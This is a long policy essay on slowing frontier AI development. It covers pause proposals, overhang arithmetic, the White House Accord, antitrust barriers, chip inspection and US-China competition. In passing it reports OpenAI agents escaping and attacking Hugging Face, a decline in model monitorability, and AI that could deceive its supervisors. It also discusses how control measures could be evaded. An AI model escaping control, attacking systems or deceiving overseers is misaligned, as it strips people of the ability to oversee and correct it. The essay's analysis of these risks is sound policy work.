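Nobody has turned findings like these into an estimate of how much a year of research would lower the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 20%, lowering it by about 0.6 percentage points would justify a year's delay for people now alive. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily lower it by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades, because they would do the easiest valuable work first. This seems plausible if today's methods are on the right track. But someone who thinks these methods will fail completely on superintelligence could expect a year of improving them to achieve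 almost nothing.

### When would a delay help most?

Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause before releasing it assumes that safety research progresses fastest once AGI exists. The history of the field partly supports that assumption. Pachocki writes that progress in alignment has usually depended on progress in AI generally. For example, researchers could not monitor models' written reasoning until models began to produce it.

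Yudkowsky and Soares think a pause after AGI exists would come too late. They argue that researchers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so.

People may also have very little time to react. thezvi quotes the policy researcher Samuel Hammond, who points out that human developers used to work slowly enough for people to study each new model and prepare for its effects before the next one arrived. Once AI carries out the whole research process, Hammond expects an advance as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. This is a bold extrapolation, but even weekly advances of that size would leave no time for a serious safety study between them.

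Suppose that AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that people can manage only one year-long pause. If they pause now, research lowers the risk to 18%. If they wait until AI is much more capable, a year of research lowers it to 10%, but by then they may be unable to pause. Waiting is better if the chance that they can still pause is above 20%. If studying the more capable AI for a year also carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, that chance has to be above about 36%. These numbers are only an example, but they show why people who agree about the value of studying advanced AI can disagree about when to pause.

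The ideal moment to delay AGI would be when AI is capable enough to help with alignment but not to defeat the people supervising it. Nobody knows when that moment will come, or whether it will come at all, because a system that understands how to align AI may also understand how to deceive its supervisors.

Carlsmith therefore prefers repeated checks to one long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new step and could continue once they met it. He also wants governments and companies to build the ability to stop before they need to use it. Guessing the right moment to stop would then matter less, though they could still miss it if one step brought a very large jump in capability.

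thezvi quotes Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as arguing that nobody at a frontier laboratory should now be working on making AI more capable. Irving also argues that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it would do more good.

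### How a delay could backfire

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely because alignment researchers would have to work with models no stronger than GPT-4, AI could advance suddenly once the pause ended, and research would move to countries with weaker safety rules. She thought that alignment was going fairly well, and that it had gone badly in earlier years because researchers had no capable models to test their ideas on.

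She was right that stronger models would reveal new problems, such as the decline in monitorability that OpenAI found in Astra. But the escape of OpenAI's agents suggests she was too optimistic about alignment. AI progress sped up sharply in 2026 even though there was no pause, so avoiding a pause does not guarantee steady progress.

**Accumulated computing power.** If a pause stopped only large training runs, companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, then use both when the pause ended. This build-up is often called an overhang. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose this trend continues during a two-year pause, and the number of chips available for the largest training run doubles each year.

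| What stops for two years | Growth in chips | Gain from better algorithms | Jump when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 4 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Training runs and chip production | None | 8 times | 8 times |
| Training runs and research on algorithms | 4 times | None | 4 times |
| All three | None | None | None |

Developers would also have reached 32 times the starting level after two years without a pause, so the pause would not make AI more powerful at that date. Without the pause, though, they would have trained several models along the way and could have learned from each. The danger of a pause is that developers would skip these intermediate models, which they could avoid by increasing computing power in stages afterward. A long pause would probably also slow progress in chips and algorithms, because companies would have less reason to invest and fewer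 chances to experiment.

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear examples, so there is little historical reason to expect a dramatic jump. But few technologies have stopped for years while their main ingredient kept getting cheaper, and software can spread faster than most inventions. Bostrom's most extreme worry is that a pause might last until people could build dangerous AI on ordinary home computers, by which point nobody could control it.

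This problem mainly affects long pauses in training. At the rates in the example, effective computing power would grow by only about 22% during a six-week delay like Anthropic's. Pacing creates less of an overhang because developers keep training new models, though some overhang would still build up if a limit on training rose more slowly than the supply of chips.

**Safety research on outdated models.** A worldwide pause would limit researchers to existing models. This objection was stronger in 2023, when they would have been limited to GPT-4. The models of 2026 show many more of the relevant failures, and researchers have not finished studying them. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* points out that nobody has repeated some important safety experiments on the newest models.

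After many years, however, the findings might no longer apply to the systems companies build next. This risk is greatest if a long ban also stops AI research, or if a single company stops while its rivals continue. A slower pace reduces this risk because it gives researchers more time with each new model.

**Late defences.** Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend people against other AI. He thinks defenders have only a short time to use the best models to secure critical computer systems. Later, they may need aligned AI to stop rogue agents or invent protection against engineered diseases.

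This is a strong argument against a careful company stopping alone, because attackers could use models from the companies that continued. It is weaker against a pause that everyone observes, because the attackers' models would stop improving too, and defenders could keep fixing weaknesses with the models they had. Hammond worries that defenders have little time before anyone can download a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Slowing down the developers of such models would give defenders more time.

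A company that withholds a finished model prevents defenders from using it. The company can reduce this problem by giving trusted security teams access first, an option it wouldn't have if it hadn't trained the model.

**Less careful developers catch up.** A leading company or country that pauses alone can gain only as much time as its lead. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. A six-month pause could therefore use up the whole American lead, if V4's test results reflect its real abilities.

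An agreement between the leading countries would last longer, but a developer outside it could still catch up through better algorithms. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, though their estimate is uncertain and it could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. A developer with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research.

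Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power could still prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts they could do so for decades. How much it matters if other developers catch up depends on how careful they are and what they would do with AGI. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that an authoritarian government could use AGI to gain permanent power. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exception for national security could move AI development into military projects, which may be more secretive and more focused on destructive uses.

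**Concentrated power.** Carlsmith's greatest concern about slowing down is that it could give too much power to too few people. This concern applies mainly to international plans that merge AI development into one project, or that rely on one country to force the others to stop. A company that stops developing AGI doesn't create this danger, and national regulators can approve an AI model without owning it, as aviation authorities approve aircraft without building them. Unrestricted development could also concentrate power in whichever company or government builds AGI first, so a delay might help if people used it to strengthen their political institutions.

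**A temporary stop could become permanent.** Bostrom fears that governments might keep extending a short pause until it became a ban in practice and people never received the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith supports several years of restraint but warns against demanding proof of safety before ending it, because humanity remains exposed to other dangers in the meantime.

Temporary stops to research do sometimes end. In 1974 biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain research on making viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it allowed that funding again. Both fields were small and lacked the public fear that AI might attract, so these cases are only modest evidence that a worldwide ban on AGI would end.

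The danger is greatest with an open-ended ban with no agreed conditions for lifting it. It hardly applies to pacing or to a delay with a fixed end date, although that date may arrive before the research is finished. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that humanity could keep to such a decision, because efforts to restrain AI will be too imperfect. If he is right, a ban is more likely to fail before alignment is solved than to last for ever.

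## Which ways of slowing down have been proposed, and could they be enforced?

Carlsmith expects efforts to restrain AI to be imperfect, but some limits would be much harder to evade than others. Proposals range from designing tools for a future slowdown to an international ban on superintelligence. The stricter ones would give researchers more time but would also need more inspectors, support from more governments and a way to punish violators.

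### The proposals, from mildest to strictest

The mildest proposal is to prepare for a slowdown. In July 2026, laboratory employees signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet, which helps explain why Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist could all sign while their companies kept competing. The request still matters, because a pause agreed in an emergency would probably fail if nobody had worked out how to check that everyone was complying. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that such measures work only if they are adopted internationally, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

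Amodei proposed three steps in September, though he does not insist on their order. Frontier developers would first let evaluators work inside their companies, much as government supervisors work among the staff of some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

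In November he outlined a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, they would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers could block a model's training as well as its release. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators, and none could pass certain levels of capability until its safety and security had improved to match.

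The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei adds that a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

A 90-day wait would limit AI to building on its own latest improvements about four times a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. The limit would matter little while each new generation takes several months to develop, but a great deal if AI could produce a much better successor every day. A company might avoid the wait, however, by making many improvements, each too small to count as significant.

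In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a pause that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer would stop certain work and notify other developers, who would stop related work too. They would study the problem, put precautions in place and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, on an agreement between the companies, on a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or on the law.

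Under this scheme, OpenAI's rivals might have had to stop related work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Only OpenAI announced a halt, although Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. A company risks less by admitting a failed test if its rivals must pause too, because they cannot use the time to overtake it. But a shared pause also gives companies a reason to choose tests they expect to pass, so someone else should choose the tests.

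In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, whether or not any system had failed a test. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said the next month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month stop might have changed little there.

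Senator Bernie Sanders wants to slow AI development by law. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow the growth of computing power but let companies keep training models on the chips they had. By September 2026 he was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An American law could bind every developer in the country, including those that refused to join a voluntary agreement, but not developers in China.

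In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, whose signatories included Hinton and Bengio. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The ban would not cover existing AI. But nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government would have to stop companies well before they reached it.

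A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, would set such a limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed. The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty easier to evade. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think the treaty could work technically but admit the political will for it does not yet exist.

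| Proposal | What triggers it | What it stops | Who checks | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Tools to be developed | Not specified |
| Amodei's law | A much more capable model, or safety that lags behind capability | Using the model to improve its successors, and in some cases training or release | Testers and embedded evaluators | After 60 to 90 days or more, or when safety catches up |
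| Coordinated pausing | A failed test | Related work at all participating companies | The companies, a shared auditor or a regulator | When the companies reach agreed safety thresholds |
| Six-month pause | Starts at once | Training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Not specified | After at least six months |
| Sanders's proposal | A new law | The most advanced AI | The American government | Depends on the law |
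| Prohibition of superintelligence | Starts at once | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | After scientific consensus and public support |
| Draft treaty | Countries join | Large training runs and dangerous research | Member states and international inspectors | When development no longer carries catastrophic risks |

Some people think one company should stop without waiting for any of this. Häggström supports a strategy called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it. A company that stopped would lose much of its influence over the technology but would give the public unusually strong evidence that its warnings were sincere.

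### September 12 and what followed

On September 12, 2026, the heads of rival companies publicly agreed that AI should advance more slowly. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that morning. Musk, who had not joined earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, wrote "Dario is right" on X. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed work. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. According to Parekh, the head of Microsoft also supported the essay, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

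Sacks, who had left the White House by then, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

By early December the companies had made some sacrifices but had not agreed on a common limit. OpenAI had postponed its plan to sell shares to the public, and Altman said it could do its safety work better as a private company. Anthropic sold shares in November, but Parekh reports that it stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it could improve its filters against misuse. It was also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model. Anthropic's self-imposed wait before a new model may help improve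 later ones is only two weeks.

Congress had not turned his proposals into law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional task force's recommendations obsolete. If legislators have to start over after each new advance, a law may always come too late.

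### What the White House Accord requires

On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the one-page document is about AI in general. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump that day ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

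According to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026), the accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. A separate internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

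None of the accord's steps slows AI down, because a company could follow them all while training larger models as fast as it could buy chips. The companies wrote that they "are committed to doing this" and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no penalty for a company that ignores it. Safety advocates replied that this does not make it enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, both called the accord only "a start".

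The Federal Trade Commission might be able to give a developer's safety promise some force. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has punished some for breaking public promises about privacy. It could try to treat a broken safety promise the same way. But Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with the misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission.

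The audits could also be weak. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules, but the problem is real. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI company has a similar reason to be lenient. Visiting auditors also see less than embedded evaluators, who can talk to staff and follow a model through its training.

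Lawsuits are another way to enforce caution. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race can reduce the risks. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The threat of paying damages can make companies prevent accidents of that size. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much damage it does, and after a catastrophe there might be no courts left to hear the case.

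### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". This is because antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree not to compete. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to withhold a better product.

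AI companies that agree with each other to slow down may break antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price before a customer had chosen an engineer. The society said price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the carmakers settled and agreed not to obstruct such devices. Judges might be more sympathetic to companies trying to prevent human extinction, but the companies cannot be sure of that before they sign an agreement.

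Sacks's challenge is harder to meet than it sounds. Each company can legally slow down on its own, but an agreement to slow down together might be illegal.

Governments could solve the antitrust problem fairly easily. Companies may lawfully campaign together for a law that slows all of them, which would make a private agreement unnecessary. The Defense Production Act also lets the American president approve certain voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor could limit how much competitors tell one another, though an agreement to obey the auditor might still break antitrust law.

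Any exemption from antitrust law should be narrow, because a few companies that controlled the pace of AI could use their agreement to keep prices high or exclude a new competitor. They should be able to agree on how long to test a model, for instance, but not on what to charge for it, and they should have to publish what they agree.

### Counting chips and watching researchers

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know who has the chips and what those chips are doing. Finding out who has them is easier, because a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and most are made in Taiwan. Inspectors could use production and sales records to list each chip's owner and location, then visit data centres to count the chips. They would have more trouble finding chips smuggled before the count began, or those that China makes itself.

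The amount of computing in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of this in practice. The table shows how long a cheater with hidden H100s would need.

| Hidden chips | To reach the draft treaty's limit (10²⁴) | To match GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | To train a model with 50 times GPT-4's computing (10²⁷) |
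|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 99 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 19 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 58 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 9.5 months |

This explains why the draft treaty requires countries to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A thousand chips could fit in an ordinary warehouse and exceed the treaty's training limit within a month, though they could not train anything close to today's frontier models. A hundred thousand chips could, but they would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites, power companies and construction workers. Inspectors could therefore probably catch anyone secretly using present methods to train a frontier model, but not every small violation.

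Better training methods would make the limit less effective. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a run at the limit four years from now would achieve as much as a run 64 times larger does today. Countries would have to keep lowering the limit or stop research into more efficient training. The draft treaty bans this research, but inspectors would find that ban much harder to enforce than the limit, because a new training method may be only a few pages of mathematics. They would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

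Inspectors who can see a data centre may still not know what it is doing. In modern training, a model spends long periods attempting tasks and learning from the results, which to an outsider can look much like serving customers. Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to check. Embedded evaluators could examine records of which model did which work. But a company might let a new model advise a researcher informally, or write training material for an older model that could then continue the research, and inspectors could not detect this from the chips alone.

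Two arms control treaties show how much inspection matters. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based nuclear missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each sent inspectors to the other's bases, and they eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles despite their mutual distrust. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Inspectors can count large clusters of chips as they counted missiles, but a laboratory can hide research on better AI methods among harmless work, much as it can with research on biological weapons.

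The comparison also has limits. AI can help a country cure diseases and write software, and missiles can't, so a country gives up less by destroying missiles than by slowing AI. And in the 1980s neither side had to worry that a company might catch up using a few thousand smuggled parts.

### Can the United States slow down if China does not?

Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, has argued that the United States cannot pause because China will not. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies. If they slow by more, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead".

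The companies can't raise this limit by slowing down gradually instead of stopping. If America has a six-month lead and continues at half speed, China catches up in a year. America makes six months of progress in that year, so slowing down has delayed its progress by only six months.

According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. DeepSeek's own estimate in April was three to six months. These figures compare released models, so they could be too low if American companies are holding back stronger ones, or too high if Chinese companies are. But by any of these estimates, an American slowdown alone would probably not provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks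 could greatly reduce the risk. That would take a larger lead or China's cooperation.

Anthropic wants to enlarge the lead by restricting China's access to chips. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, the company calls democracies' advantage in computing power substantial and credits American export controls for part of it (Anthropic). Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most important factor governments can control. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. China has also obtained restricted chips through smugglers and front companies.

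Export controls on chips could help or hinder an agreement. They give the United States time, and something to offer China in return for inspections. But Chinese leaders may suspect that Americans who propose slowing down while withholding chips want to stay ahead.

The ceiling may also be less strict than it looks. *America First* suggests that Chinese progress may depend partly on American models that Chinese companies can study and copy. If so, a slowdown by American laboratories would slow China too, and the lead would last longer. The essay presents this as speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign model depends on American ones. The idea is plausible if Chinese companies mainly copy, but less so if they are close enough to make their own discoveries. It would also work only if American companies slowed their public releases, since foreign companies can copy little of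 their internal work unless someone steals it.

The evidence for Bessent's prediction about China is mixed. When the American companies called for pacing in September, Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China. But in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

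An essay is not a policy, and Chinese officials may talk about global governance partly because it could give China more influence over the rules. But the Chinese Communist Party does not want to lose control of AI any more than the American government does. If each government refuses to slow down because it assumes the other will refuse, they could end up racing even if both would have agreed to slow down together.

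The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to use a dialogue planned for September, with Bessent leading the American side, to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. It did not expect a treaty. During a Chinese state visit that month, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline does not slow development, but it could stop one government from mistaking an attack by runaway AI agents for an attack by the other. Regular reports might also show each side that the other has trouble controlling its systems too.

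The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is not enough, because a danger on the scale Amodei describes would not stop at the coalition's borders. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification, and it calls for an international body with the authority to certify dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Countries that bear the risk without building the technology would then have a say. But a UN body could inspect American and Chinese data centres only if both governments allowed it, so those two would probably have to reach an agreement first.

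### The case against any slowdown

The strongest case against slowing down is that the mild proposals would achieve little and the strict ones would be dangerous. A voluntary accord binds nobody, and a 60-day wait leaves companies free to continue most of their research. To stop AI from advancing anywhere for ten years, governments would have to track chips worldwide, restrict what scientists may study, and punish countries that refused. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could mean bombing an illegal data centre as a last resort. If the data centre belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, bombing it could start a nuclear war.

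The people who enforced such a system would have enormous power. Whoever decided which training runs were safe could approve their own and forbid everyone else's. A government might exempt its army or intelligence agencies, which would then have far stronger AI than its citizens, its courts or any other country. Monitoring that began with large data centres might spread to ordinary computers as training became cheaper. A dictator would find these powers useful even if their creators had only wanted to prevent extinction.

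Slower public progress could also widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. A company that delays a release for safety may still use the model itself, and the few people with access could gain an advantage in business, science or politics. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would make this worse by protecting them from new competitors. If only democracies obeyed the rules, an authoritarian government might get AGI first.

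Opponents can also point to patients who would die waiting for cures. Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine the models because they are so complex, and he expects existing agencies to catch people who misuse them.

The most serious of these objections is the danger of concentrated power, but it applies to some proposals more than others. A law that made five companies wait 90 days would give a regulator little power. A worldwide ban is more dangerous, especially if it has exceptions for governments. If it applied to everyone, including armies, nobody could use superintelligence to dominate others while the ban lasted. The worst arrangement would stop private companies and the public but let a few officials continue in secret.

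Racing could also concentrate power in whichever company or government reached AGI first. People who fear concentrated power therefore have reason to oppose both a world authority with secret exceptions and an unrestricted race. They could still support limits that apply to governments as well as companies, expire unless legislatures renew them, and let courts and outside inspectors check the people in charge.

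None of the mild measures adopted by December 2026 would stop a company determined to build superintelligence, so the complaint that they achieve little is partly right. But some would make stricter limits easier to enforce later. Evaluators embedded in a laboratory can learn what cheating looks like there, and a register of chips takes years to build. If governments wait until the danger is obvious, they may have to choose between doing nothing and using force.
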